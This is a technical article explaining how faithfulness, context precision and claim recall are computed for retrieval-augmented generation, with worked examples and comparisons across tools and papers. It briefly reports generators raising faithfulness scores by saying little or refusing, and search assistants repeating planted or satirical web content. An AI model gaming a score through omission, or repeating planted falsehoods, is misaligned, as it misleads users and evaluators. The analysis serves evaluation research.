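# Measuring faithfulness, context precision and claim recall in retrieval-augmented generation

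## The texts, claims and labels behind the scores

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using a collection of documents, so it does not depend on its training alone. A retriever searches the collection for passages relevant to the question, and the language model, called the generator, writes an answer from the question and those passages. Developers commonly diagnose a RAG system with three scores: faithfulness (how much of the answer the passages support), context precision (how many of the passages are relevant) and claim recall (how much of a known good answer the passages contain). All three are computed by splitting a text into small statements and comparing each statement with another text.

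*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave RAG its name. Its system split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks and used a neural network to turn each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. The system also turned each question into a vector, and the retriever returned the k chunks whose vectors matched it best (k was 5 or 10 during training). The generator took the question and one of these chunks as input, and the system combined the predictions across chunks. Later designs are often simpler. Developers can just add the retrieved text to the prompt of an ordinary language model, as Es, James and colleagues (2023) describe in *Ragas*.

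Es and colleagues give two reasons to use retrieval. A model has no information about events after its training, and it is poor at memorising facts that its training text rarely mentions. Retrieval helps with both problems, but it doesn't guarantee that the retrieved text supports the answer. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people check biographies from PerplexityAI, a commercial system with a search engine, against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 71.5% of the statements, whereas text copied from the right Wikipedia page would have scored 100%.

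### Why one grade is not enough

A single mark works for a one-word answer but badly for a long one, because long answers mix good and bad statements, even within a sentence. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 separate facts per ChatGPT sentence, and about 40% of the sentences combined supported facts with unsupported ones. A grader who fails any text containing an error would give zero to both of the short biographies they use as an example, although two thirds of the facts are supported in one and a tenth in the other.

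A single verdict on a long text also tends to miss errors confined to a small part of it. In *RefChecker*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) tested this with seven automatic checkers on 2,100 human-labelled model responses. Each checker judged the responses whole and then statement by statement, with the worst statement deciding the verdict on the response. Judging by statement raised macro-F1, which counts both missed errors and false alarms, by about 10 points on average. Splitting a response therefore helps even when only one verdict is needed. The case for splitting is stronger still in medicine, where, as Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedRAGChecker*, a whole-answer score can hide an isolated mistake that matters clinically.

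A developer can't tell from an overall score alone which part of a RAG system to fix. In *RAGChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) compared eight systems, including one that paired GPT-4 with BM25, a retriever that matches keywords, and one that paired the open model Llama3-70B with E5-Mistral, a retriever that compares vectors. The two systems scored 50.3 and 50.2 overall for agreement with the reference answers. However, BM25 had found 74.0% of the needed information and E5-Mistral 83.5%, while GPT-4 used 61.4% of the needed information it received and Llama3-70B only 57.6%. The developer of the GPT-4 system should therefore look at the retriever first.

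### Four texts and two operations

This kind of evaluation uses four texts: the question, the retrieved chunks, the generated answer and a reference answer, which the evaluators accept as correct and complete. *ragR* (2026), an R package for building and assessing RAG systems, logs all four for every question. The first three come from running the system, but somebody has to supply the reference answer.

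Evaluators then use an extractor to split a text into claims, each of which is one checkable statement, and a checker to determine whether a given text supports a claim. Both are usually language models, and the same model can do both jobs. Ru and colleagues, for example, used Llama3-70B for both.

Suppose a user asks, "When did the Golden Gate Bridge open, and how long is its main span?" The retriever returns two chunks. One reads, "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in May 1937. Its main span measures 4,200 feet." The other is about ferries on San Francisco Bay. The generator outputs, "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, has a main span of 4,600 feet and carries six lanes of traffic." An extractor splits this sentence into three claims, and a checker compares each claim with the chunks.

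| Claim from the answer | Evidence in the chunks | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. | "opened in May 1937" | Entailed |
| The Golden Gate Bridge has a main span of 4,600 feet. | "measures 4,200 feet" | Contradicted |
| The Golden Gate Bridge carries six lanes of traffic. | nothing about lanes | Neutral |

Hu and colleagues label a claim as entailed if a reader can infer it directly from the text, contradicted if it conflicts with the text, and neutral if the text does not contain enough information to decide. Many tools use only two labels. Ru and colleagues record a claim as entailed or not entailed, and Es and colleagues instruct their checker to answer yes or no. Both methods count contradicted and neutral claims as unsupported.

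For computing faithfulness that is enough, though it throws away something a developer may want to know. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical RAG system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts both kinds as unfaithful and still keeps them apart. A contradiction there might be a wrong dose, where the guideline has the right one. An unsupported addition is a clinical claim with no basis in the guideline at all. The two call for different repairs, and how often each occurs depends on the material the model works from. In Hu and colleagues' human labels, contradicted claims made up 25% of the total when models answered from memory, 13% when they had retrieved web pages and 6% when they had a clean source text. (The three settings used different questions and tasks, so the better context may not deserve all the credit for the drop.)

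### Which comparison feeds which score

The three scores differ in where the claims come from and in what the checker compares them with.

| Score | Claims come from | Checker compares them with | Needs a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | the generated answer | the retrieved chunks | No |
| Claim recall | the reference answer | the retrieved chunks together | Yes |
| Context precision | the reference answer | each retrieved chunk separately | Yes |

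Faithfulness is the share of answer claims that the chunks entail. Claim recall is the share of reference claims that the chunks entail. Context precision is the share of chunks that the checker labels relevant, meaning that the chunk entails at least one reference claim.

Suppose the reference answer for the bridge question is "It opened in 1937, and its main span is 4,200 feet long." The bridge chunk entails both of these claims and the ferry chunk entails neither, so claim recall is perfect and context precision is one half. Faithfulness is one third, since the chunks support only one of the generated answer's three claims, the opening date. The retriever returned the evidence for both reference claims along with one irrelevant chunk, and the generator got the length wrong even though the correct figure was in its prompt.

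Claim recall and context precision, the last two rows of the table, don't use the generated answer, so a developer can compute them before running the generator, and changing the generator doesn't affect them. In Ru and colleagues' results, claim recall stays at 74.0% for all four generators paired with BM25, while faithfulness ranges from 87.9% to 93.2%. Faithfulness doesn't use the reference answer, so a developer can compute it on questions from real users that nobody has answered by hand. Es and colleagues designed their tool for that situation, which they consider the usual one.

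Faithfulness checks only what the answer states, so it does not measure what the answer leaves out. *MAM-AI* does not count omissions and refusals as unfaithful, because an answer that declines to engage "invents nothing". A generator can therefore raise its faithfulness score by saying very little. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) measured this effect on a benchmark with a complete record of the relevant facts. Among the frontier models tested, grok-4.3 had the highest share of supported claims, 0.89, but it covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and came last once the ranking took coverage into account. Detecting such omissions requires a reference answer, whose claims are compared with the generated answer to give a score called answer recall.

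### Faithfulness and truth

Faithfulness measures whether an answer agrees with the retrieved text, even if that text is wrong. The Golden Gate Bridge does carry six lanes, but the claim that it does counts against faithfulness because neither chunk mentions them. If the bridge chunk had contained a misprint giving the opening year as 1973, an answer of 1973 would have been entailed and therefore perfectly faithful.

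Google's AI Overviews provided a public example of the second case. These are summaries that a language model writes from pages the search engine finds, and they appear above the search results. In May 2024 users asked how many rocks they should eat, and the feature answered from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google's *AI Overviews* post explains that the summary "faithfully linked" to one of the only websites that dealt with the question. The same post traces the advice to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza to a discussion forum. People can also plant such material on purpose. In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an invented ranking of technology journalists by hot-dog eating and put himself first. ChatGPT and Google were repeating it within 24 hours, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved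 hot dog eating glory*. A summary that kept to that page would have received a full faithfulness score.

A retrieved passage can also mislead by leaving something out. In an example from Ji and colleagues, their text checker calculated a 93% probability that the retrieved evidence entailed the claim "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". The evidence did not mention Reye's syndrome, the rare and dangerous illness that makes doctors avoid giving aspirin to such children.

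A generator can also make true claims that the retrieved passages don't support, using what it learned in training. On a set of real search questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may have followed from clues in the passages, but a checker would have to reject the rest as unsupported.

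Ru and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how often support in the retrieved chunks differs from support in the reference answer. For GPT-4 with BM25, faithfulness was 87.9%, but the reference answers supported only 61.0% of the claims in the model's answers. The shares they report imply that about 30% of the claims had support in the chunks but not in the reference answer. Another 3.4% had support in the reference answer but not in any chunk. Most of that 30% could be true, since reference answers leave out many true things. The 30% is therefore an upper bound on the share of claims that are faithful but false, provided that the reference answers and the checker's labels are correct.

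Confusing faithfulness with factual correctness causes practical problems. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied models that grade answers to general-knowledge questions against short reference answers. A grader that requires the reference answer to support every detail will mark a correct extra detail as a hallucination. Telling the grader to judge correctness instead of support improved its agreement with human labels of factual correctness for most combinations of grader and answering model. Valjakka and colleagues say faithfulness is still often the intended target for RAG, which seems right. Es and colleagues want the retrieved text to justify the answer, and a lawyer who has to cite a source has little use for a true statement that appears in none of the documents. Someone has to check separately whether the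 documents themselves are true.

### Where the method came from

Scoring a text by its small statements is older than RAG. Min and colleagues compare their "atomic facts" to the content units that Nenkova and Passonneau used for summaries in 2004. In May 2023, *FActScore* applied the idea to long texts by language models, defining the score as the percentage of atomic facts that a chosen source supports. Min and colleagues did not want to assume one global truth, so they checked each fact only against a source that the reader trusts, in their case Wikipedia. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, and they built an automatic version whose estimates came within 2% of the human score.

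Four months later, Es and colleagues applied the idea to RAG in the tool RAGAS, using the retrieved passages instead of Wikipedia. On questions drawn from 50 Wikipedia pages, its faithfulness score matched human judges' choice of answer in 95% of comparisons. These comparisons were fairly easy, since one answer was written with access to the source page and the other without it. At that point, RAGAS scored retrieval using sentences rather than claims. A language model labelled sentences as crucial to the question, and the score was the share of retrieved sentences with that label. This score matched the human judges' choice 70% of the time, and the model did worst on long passages.

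*RAGChecker* (Ru and colleagues, 2024) applies claim-based scoring to retrieval as well as to the answer. It uses the extractor and checker from *RefChecker*, and it compares the retrieved chunks with the claims in a reference answer to compute claim recall and context precision as described above. The retrieval scores therefore need reference answers, which RAGAS was designed to avoid. Claim-based scoring is still in use. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) used RAGAS faithfulness, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, to compare hundreds of RAG configurations.

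## Turning claim labels into the three scores

Once a checker has compared the claims with the retrieved chunks, computing the scores is a matter of counting. For a single question, Ru and colleagues use these formulas:

- Faithfulness = entailed answer claims ÷ all answer claims
- Claim recall = entailed reference claims ÷ all reference claims
- Context precision = relevant chunks ÷ k, the number of retrieved chunks

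A verbose generator produces more answer claims, and a detailed reference answer contains more reference claims, but the developer usually sets k to the same value for every question. These differences matter when someone averages the scores over many questions or when a divisor is zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a library runs a chatbot on its web pages, and a visitor asks, "How do I borrow a laptop from the Elm Street branch?" The retriever returns four chunks.

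| Chunk | Text |
|---|---|
| d1 | "Laptop borrowers must have a library card and be at least 16 years old. Tablets have no age limit." |
| d2 | "The Elm Street branch is in the northern district." |
| d3 | "A laptop loan lasts seven days. The late fee is £5 a day for laptops and 20p a day for books." |
| d4 | "Branches in the northern district lend laptops on weekdays only." |

The reference answer is "You need a library card and must be at least 16. The loan lasts seven days. Elm Street lends laptops on weekdays only, and the late fee is £5 a day." An extractor splits it into five claims.

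| Reference claim | Entailed by |
|---|---|
| r1: A laptop borrower needs a library card. | d1 |
| r2: A laptop borrower must be at least 16. | d1 |
| r3: A laptop loan lasts seven days. | d3 |
| r4: The Elm Street branch lends laptops on weekdays only. | no single chunk |
| r5: The late fee for a laptop is £5 a day. | d3 |

The generator outputs an answer containing six claims: "You need a library card and must be at least 16. You can keep the laptop for seven days. Elm Street is in the northern district. The laptop comes with a charger, and the late fee is £2 a day."

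| Answer claim | Label |
|---|---|
| a1: A laptop borrower needs a library card. | Entailed by d1 |
| a2: A laptop borrower must be at least 16. | Entailed by d1 |
| a3: A laptop loan lasts seven days. | Entailed by d3 |
| a4: The Elm Street branch is in the northern district. | Entailed by d2 |
| a5: The laptop comes with a charger. | Neutral |
| a6: The late fee for a laptop is £2 a day. | Contradicted by d3 |

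The chunks entail four of the six answer claims, so faithfulness is 4/6, or about 0.67. Individual chunks entail four of the five reference claims, so claim recall is 4/5, or 0.8. Only two of the four chunks, d1 and d3, entail a reference claim, so context precision is 2/4, or 0.5. Chunk d2 supports a4, but it counts as irrelevant because relevance depends only on the reference claims.

None of the three formulas depends on the order of the chunks. If the retriever had put d3 first and d1 last, every score would be the same. Some other tools give a higher score when the retriever ranks relevant chunks higher.

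### Why context precision counts chunks

Ru and colleagues decided against measuring context precision as the share of claims in the retrieved text that are relevant, although this might seem more consistent with the other two scores. They did so because RAG systems usually cut documents into chunks of a fixed size, and a chunk with useful information often contains other material as well. Even the best possible retriever would then score below 100%, and the highest possible score would depend on the documents and on how the developer had split them.

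In the library example, suppose the retriever had returned only d1 and d3. Together they contain six claims, four of which are in the reference answer (the other two are about tablets and books). Precision by claim would be 4/6, even though the retriever had made no mistake. If the developer made each sentence a separate chunk, the retriever could leave out the sentence on tablets, which would raise precision by claim to 4/5. Precision by chunk would be 1.0 in both cases.

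Context precision gives a chunk with one useful sentence in a page of irrelevant text the same credit as a chunk with only useful sentences. A longer chunk also has more chances to contain a reference claim, and Ru and colleagues found that context precision rose with chunk size, so it isn't a fair way to compare chunk sizes. They list their retrieval measures among the limitations of their tool, and suggest that future measures consider how dense, varied and coherent the retrieved text is.

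### One chunk at a time or all together

No single chunk supports r4, the claim that Elm Street lends laptops on weekdays only. But d2 places Elm Street in the northern district and d4 gives the rule for that district, so the two chunks together support r4. A checker that compares r4 with each of the four chunks separately will reject it every time, but one that treats them as a single text should accept it, which raises claim recall from 0.8 to 1.0.

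Ru and colleagues' formulas can be read either way, because they use the same symbol for entailment by one chunk and by the whole set. For claim recall and faithfulness, the joined text seems the better choice in principle, because the generator usually gets all the chunks in one prompt and can combine them. If the answer had included r4, a chunk-by-chunk check would have marked a sound inference as unsupported.

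Checking chunk by chunk still has practical advantages. Context precision requires a label for every pair of reference claim and chunk, and a program can compute claim recall from those labels by counting each claim that at least one chunk entails. Checking chunks separately also keeps the input short. Ru and colleagues gave their generators 20 chunks of 300 tokens (words or parts of words), which makes about 6,000 tokens of joined text. Some small checkers can't process that much at once, so Hu and colleagues split long source texts into pieces of, for example, 200 tokens and combined the results afterwards. However, separate checks require many more comparisons. GPT-4's answers in Ru and colleagues' tests had 12 claims on average, so checking one answer against 20 separate chunks takes about 240 decisions, compared with 12 for the joined text.

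A developer who has the resources should compute claim recall both ways. If the checker makes no errors, the difference between the two scores is the share of reference claims that need evidence from more than one chunk (0.2 in this example, because of r4).

Context precision stays at 0.5 whichever method the developer uses for claim recall, because neither d2 nor d4 entails a reference claim by itself. This score can mislead, because a complete answer needs all four chunks, including the two counted as irrelevant. If a developer tuned the retriever until it dropped d2 and d4, context precision would rise from 0.5 to 1.0, but the generator would lose the evidence for r4. Chunk-by-chunk claim recall would stay at 0.8, and only recall on the joined text would reflect the loss, falling from 1.0 to 0.8.

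### Sorting the answer's claims further

Besides checking each answer claim against the chunks, Ru and colleagues compare it with the reference answer, which gives four combinations.

| Answer claim | In the chunks? | In the reference answer? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3 | Yes | Yes | None (the desired outcome) |
| a4 | Yes, in d2 | No | Noise sensitivity |
| a5, a6 | No | No | Hallucination |
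| None here | No | Yes | Self-knowledge |

Each measure is a share of all the answer's claims. Hallucination is 2/6, self-knowledge is 0 and noise sensitivity is 1/6. Ru and colleagues split noise sensitivity according to the type of chunk the claim came from. Claim a4 came from d2, which counts as irrelevant, so it adds to irrelevant noise sensitivity. If the answer had repeated the statement in d1 that tablets have no age limit, that claim would have added to relevant noise sensitivity.

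The names of these measures are harsher than their definitions. Ru and colleagues call any claim that the reference answer doesn't support "incorrect", but a4 is true and the charger in a5 may well exist. The names are also too harsh for d2, which is half of the evidence for r4. The measures penalize the wrong late fee in a6 no more than the charger, a drawback that Ru and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest weighting neutral and contradicted claims differently. Hu and colleagues had already mentioned one possible scheme, which scores an entailed claim 1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1. Averaged over the six claims, this scheme gives the answer 3/6. If a second neutral claim replaced the wrong fee, the average would rise to 4/6, while faithfulness would stay at 4/6.

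An answer claim counts towards faithfulness if it is in the chunks, self-knowledge if it is only in the reference answer, and hallucination if it is in neither. The three scores must therefore sum to 1. Here, faithfulness is 4/6, hallucination is 2/6 and self-knowledge is 0. Checking the sum is an easy way to test any program that computes these scores. In Ru and colleagues' results, the totals for all eight systems are within 0.1 percentage points of 100%. For example, GPT-4 with the keyword retriever BM25 has 87.9% faithfulness, 8.7% hallucination and 3.4% self-knowledge. The scores in the sample output from their code repository, 70.8%, 4.2% and 25.0%, also sum to 100%.

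In a similar test, the share of claims that the reference answer supports, plus hallucination and the two kinds of noise sensitivity, should come to at least 1. The total can exceed 1 because an extra claim that appears in both a relevant and an irrelevant chunk counts under both kinds of noise. But in Ru and colleagues' finance questions, the figures for the model Mixtral with BM25 are 46.4%, 6.7%, 37.4% and 6.4%, which add up to 96.9%. The paper doesn't explain the missing 3.1 points. Faithfulness, hallucination and self-knowledge do sum to 100% for the same system, so a developer who ran only that test would miss the gap.

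LatticeFlow AI, a company that tests AI systems, defines hallucination in the same way but makes fewer comparisons. Its test compares each claim with the retrieved text, then compares only the unsupported claims with the reference answer. This is enough to measure hallucination and self-knowledge, but noise sensitivity also requires knowing which supported claims are missing from the reference answer.

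Context utilization is the only generator measure that counts reference claims. It is the share of the reference claims in the chunks that also appear in the answer. With chunk-by-chunk checking, the checker finds r1, r2, r3 and r5 in the chunks. The answer contains the first three, so context utilization is 3/4, or 0.75. If the checker reads the joined text, it also finds r4, and context utilization falls to 3/5, or 0.6. The choice of method therefore affects whether the retriever or the generator appears to be at fault. With chunk-by-chunk checking, the retriever seems to have missed something, since claim recall is 0.8, and the generator seems to have used most of what it got. With the joined text, claim recall is 1, so the lost claims are all attributed to the generator.

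Multiplying claim recall by context utilization gives 0.6 either way, which is also the answer recall, since the answer states three of the five reference claims. For a single question, answer recall can exceed this product only if the answer states reference claims that the chunks lack. This seems to have happened in a sample output from Ru and colleagues' tool in the documentation of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building RAG systems. Its percentages fit a reference answer with 11 claims, of which the chunks contain six and the answer states three, with only one claim in both the chunks and the answer. The answer must then have stated two reference claims that the chunks lack, but the output gives self-knowledge as 0.0. An unsupported answer claim may have been more specific than the reference claims and implied them. Otherwise the checker was inconsistent. Faithfulness, hallucination and self-knowledge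 still sum to 100%, so that test checks the arithmetic but can't show that the labels are right.

### Averaging over many questions

There are two common ways to combine the results for hundreds or thousands of questions into one score for a system. Suppose one answer has two claims, both supported, and another has 18 claims, nine of them supported. Averaging by answer (macro-averaging) gives (1.0 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. Averaging by claim (micro-averaging, or pooling) gives (2 + 9) ÷ (2 + 18) = 0.55.

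The average by answer counts each question once, so it is useful to a developer who wants to know how well the system handles a typical question. The average by claim is for someone who cares about the total amount of unsupported text, such as an editor who has to check everything the system writes. That editor would find nine unsupported claims among 20, and the average by answer, 0.75, would understate the work. The average by claim is lower than the average by answer exactly when longer answers tend to be less faithful.

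Hu and colleagues average by answer, as does deepset's *FaithfulnessEvaluator*, a component of the open-source toolkit Haystack. The evaluator also returns each answer's score and a label of 0 or 1 for every statement, so a user can later calculate the average over all statements. *DisasterVLG* (2026), which evaluates descriptions of disaster images, uses both methods. Its main scores are averages by response, but its breakdown into matched, contradicted and extra claims pools all claims, which gives longer responses more weight.

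Benchmarks made of several datasets also require averaging across datasets. Ru and colleagues' paper gives each of its ten datasets equal weight in the overall figures, so a set of 71 questions about AI research papers counts as much as a set of 511 biomedical questions. For GPT-4 with BM25, this gives a faithfulness score of 87.9%. Weighting the datasets by their number of questions gives 87.0%, and weighting them by their approximate number of answer claims gives about 86.2%. The figure falls because some of the longest answers were among the least faithful. On finance questions, GPT-4 averaged 15 claims per answer and 79.9% faithfulness, compared with four claims and 91.7% on questions about novels.

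Differences of this size need not change a ranking. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests how many of the papers in expert-written surveys AI research agents can find. Recall was 0.5 to 1.7 points higher when averaged by survey than when all the papers were pooled (22.14% against 20.92% for OpenAI's o3), and the seven agents kept the same order. But such differences are large enough to spoil a comparison between publications. *SOPO* (2026), which covers the detection of hallucinated passages, found that its scores on the benchmark RAGTruth didn't match those in an earlier paper, partly because the earlier paper had averaged over tasks while the benchmark's standard method pools the counts. To compare the results fairly, the researchers had to calculate the number of correct and incorrect detections in each task from the published scores.

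For context precision, averaging by question and pooling all the chunks usually give the same result, because the retriever usually returns the same number of chunks for every question. The results can differ when that number varies. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), which studies language models as judges of relevance, therefore calculates precision and recall both ways for two collections that average about 71 and 105 documents per query.

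Averaging preserves some relationships between scores but not others. Faithfulness, hallucination and self-knowledge still sum to 1 if all three cover the same answers with the same weights. Claim recall times context utilization no longer has a fixed relation to answer recall, because an average of products generally differs from a product of averages. Similarly, average F1 generally differs from the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Ru and colleagues use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as an overall grade for an answer. On their Wikipedia questions, GPT-4 with BM25 had an average precision of 56.9% and an average recall of 50.0%. The harmonic mean of these is 53.2%, but the paper reports an F1 of 46.7%, lower than either average, so F1 must have been calculated for each answer first. An answer with high precision and almost no recall gets an F1 near zero,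 and enough of these pull down the average.

### Answers without claims

A generator that replies "I can't find that in the documents" has made no claim about the subject. If the extractor returns an empty list, faithfulness is 0/0, which is undefined, and the evaluator has to decide how to handle it. Suppose system A answers 80 of 100 questions with an average faithfulness of 0.90 and refuses the other 20, while system B answers all 100 with an average of 0.85. System A's average is 0.90 if refusals are excluded, 0.92 if they count as 1, and 0.72 if they count as 0, so it ranks below system B only in the last case.

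| Treatment of refusals | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Score them 0 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Score them 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

System A scores higher under two of the rules and much lower under the other. Averaging by claim effectively drops the refusals, since they add nothing to either count, and a developer may not notice this. *DisasterVLG* leaves a response out of the average for any score that is undefined for it, so scores from the same run can cover different numbers of responses.

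A refusal contains no unsupported claims, which is a reason to score it 1, but a system that refused every question would then get a perfect score. Scoring refusals 0 prevents this but treats an honest refusal the same as a fully invented answer. Excluding refusals is probably the best default, because faithfulness then measures only the claims the system made, as long as the number of refusals appears next to the score. Without that number, a reader can't tell a careful system from one that answers only the easy questions.

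The sum of faithfulness, hallucination and self-knowledge can reveal an inconsistent rule for scoring refusals. Suppose the three averages are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 over the 80 questions system A answered. If a program drops the refusals from faithfulness but counts them as 0 in the other two, the total is 0.90 + 0.064 + 0.016 = 0.98. If it counts them as 0 in all three, the total is 0.80, the share of questions with an answer. Ru and colleagues report totals of about 100%, so they either had almost no answers without claims or did not score them 0 on all three measures.

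A refusal is correct if the retrieved chunks contained nothing useful, though the retriever may then be at fault. If claim recall for that question was 1.0, the generator had everything it needed and failed to use it. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, found that a scorer modelled on a benchmark's official one could give credit for a refusal whenever the exact wording of the correct answer was missing from the retrieved text, even if the text expressed the same fact in other words. The paper defines a stricter version that gives 0 to refusals on answerable questions.

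*MARO* (2026) tests its question-answering system for Korean policy reports on 100 questions, 90 of which the reports could answer. It gives one set of correctness figures for those 90 questions and another for all 100, in which a clean refusal of an unanswerable question can earn full credit. It also counts refusals separately and treats a clean refusal of an answerable question as a false refusal.

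To do this, an evaluator has to recognise a refusal. *MARO* counts a reply as a clean refusal if it contains the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" and is shorter than 400 characters. This rule matched the human reviewers' verdicts on 67 of 80 replies to unanswerable questions. The language model that judged the answers also recorded whether each refusal was correct, but its verdicts matched the human ones on only 45 of the 80.

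Some replies look like refusals but contain a claim. "The library doesn't lend laptops" doesn't help the visitor, but it is a statement about the library, and the chunks contradict it. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of when RAG systems should decline to answer, treats an unsupported denial like this as an attempted answer, and as a wrong one if the question was answerable. An extractor may also make the opposite mistake and turn "I can't find that in the documents" into a claim about the documents. A checker that finds no such sentence in the chunks will label the claim neutral, so the refusal gets 0/1 rather than 0/0 and enters the average as a completely unfaithful answer. Identifying refusals before extraction prevents this.

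Unanswerable questions also affect the retrieval scores. If the correct response is a refusal, the reference answer has no claims about the subject, so claim recall is 0/0. Context precision is still defined, because its divisor is k, but it is always 0 because there are no reference claims for a chunk to entail. In a test set like *MARO*'s, with ten unanswerable questions in 100, a perfect retriever could reach an average context precision of only 0.90. A developer should calculate both retrieval scores on the answerable questions alone.

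## One metric name, several definitions

The formulas so far come from Ru and colleagues' tool, RAGChecker. Other tools use the same names for different quantities, so two evaluators can report different scores for the same answer without either making a mistake. In the library example, with the same chunks, answer and labels, context precision is 0.50, 0.75 or 0.83 and faithfulness is 0.67 or 0.83, depending on the tool.

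### Context precision

In 2023, RAGAS (now written Ragas in its documentation) scored retrieval by counting sentences. Its current score, defined in Ragas' *Context Precision*, is higher when relevant chunks are ranked first. The calculation starts with the precision at each rank, which is the share of chunks from the top of the list down to that rank that are relevant.

| Rank | Chunk | Relevant? | Precision at this rank |
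|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | Yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | d2 | No | 1/2 |
| 3 | d3 | Yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | d4 | No | 2/4 |

The formula averages these values over the relevant chunks only, which gives (1 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.83. The same page also describes the score as the mean of the precision "for each chunk". A programmer who followed that description would average all four values and get 0.67.

The plain share of relevant chunks is 0.50 in any order. The ranked score is 1.0 if the retriever puts d1 and d3 first and 0.42 if it puts them last. In the Ragas documentation's own example, the question is where the Eiffel Tower is, and the retriever returns one chunk that places it in Paris and another about the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin. The irrelevant Berlin chunk costs nothing in second place, where the score is 1.0, but in first place it halves the score. (The documentation shows the drop for a variant that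 compares chunks with the generated answer instead of the reference answer.)

As *ragR* points out, chunks below the last useful one don't affect this score, so it doesn't measure how much irrelevant material the retriever returned. If the library's retriever added 16 irrelevant chunks after d4, the ranked score would stay at 0.83, while the plain share would fall from 0.50 to 0.10.

The open-source evaluation tool DeepEval uses the same ranked formula. DeepEval's *Contextual Precision* explains that order matters because language models tend to give more attention to earlier chunks. This makes the score useful for tuning a reranker, a model that re-sorts the retrieved chunks. A developer who wants to keep irrelevant text out of the prompt needs the plain share, which Splunk's *Context Precision* measures. Ragas also offers a plain share, in a variant that compares document IDs instead of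 texts. In its example, the first and last of four retrieved documents are relevant and the score is 0.5, while the ranked formula would give 0.75.

Confusing the two definitions can affect how people interpret an experiment. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five ways of retrieving ten passages for each of 250 questions. They used DeepEval, but they describe its contextual precision as the fraction of retrieved passages that are relevant. Plain vector search scored 0.809. The worst method, which had a language model rephrase each question in three ways and then pooled the passages found for each phrasing, scored 0.671. Bal and Puhan think the rephrasing brought in irrelevant passages. However, they ranked the pooled passages by how many phrasings had found them and broke ties by document ID, which is unrelated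 to relevance. A score that depends on rank could fall for that reason alone, even if the method retrieved as many relevant passages as plain vector search. Calculating the fraction of relevant passages for both methods would show which explanation is right.

Tools also define a relevant chunk differently. The 0.83 above uses Ru and colleagues' rule that a chunk must entail a reference claim by itself. A sample prompt in DeepEval's documentation has the judge decide whether each chunk was "remotely useful" in arriving at the expected answer. Chunks d2 and d4 would probably pass, since together they show that Elm Street lends laptops only on weekdays. All four chunks would then be relevant, and both the ranked score and the plain share would be 1.0.

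### Context precision that depends on the answer

MedRAGChecker, the tool that Ji and colleagues built for medical answers, defines context precision in yet another way. They tested it on four sets of biomedical questions. PubMedQA is based on research abstracts and MedQuAD on US government health websites, while LiveQA and MedRedQA contain questions from the public. GPT-4.1 extracted and labelled claims, and three medical models with seven or eight billion parameters learned to imitate it. These smaller models check a claim for about $0.0004, a fiftieth of what GPT-4.1 costs. They also generated the answers being tested.

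MedRAGChecker counts a chunk towards context precision if the checker cites it as evidence for at least one supported claim in the generated answer. In the library example, d1 supports a1 and a2, d2 supports a4, and d3 supports a3, so three of the four chunks count and the score is 0.75. This definition needs no reference answer, but it makes a retrieval score depend on the generator. If the chatbot had replied only that borrowers need a library card, the score for the same four chunks would have been 0.25.

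Ji and colleagues kept the retrieval settings fixed, so their results show how large this effect can be. On PubMedQA, claim recall barely changed between the three generators (97.2% to 97.9%), but context precision ranged from 32.9% to 49.9%. The exact figures are doubtful because two tables in the paper give different values, although both list GPT-4.1 as the teacher. The generator with 32.9% context precision in one table has 53.2% in the other. On MedRedQA, another generator's faithfulness is 82.4% in one table and 32.0% in the other.

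### Supported claims or uncontradicted claims

Ragas' *Faithfulness* is the share of answer claims that follow from the retrieved text, the same definition used so far. In the Ragas example, the retrieved text describes Einstein as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. An answer that says he was born in Germany on 20 March scores 0.5 because one of its two claims is supported. The library answer scores 4/6, or 0.67.

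DeepEval also divides accepted claims by all claims, but it accepts more of them. According to DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, a claim is truthful if it "does not contradict any facts presented in the retrieval_context". No chunk mentions chargers, so a5 passes. Only the wrong late fee fails, so the library answer scores 5/6, or 0.83.

The FAQ on the same page describes a stricter rule: "a real-world truth absent from the retrieved text still counts as unfaithful". Elsewhere, Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, describes the metric as a count of the claims that the retrieved context supports. A user who read only those descriptions would expect 0.67 for the library answer.

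To get that score, the user has to switch on an option called penalize_ambiguous_claims, which is off by default. A developer who writes as eyanpen, in *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, gives the two calculations:

- Default = (all claims − contradicted claims) ÷ all claims
- With the option = (all claims − contradicted claims − undecided claims) ÷ all claims

The developer had asked a RAG system a technical question about 5G networks. The system produced a detailed answer, although the retriever had found little more than tables of contents. The checker marked all 20 claims as undecided, so the score was 1.00 by default and would have been 0.00 with the option. eyanpen also found that the checker sometimes marked a reasonable summary of the retrieved details as undecided, so the option can be too strict.

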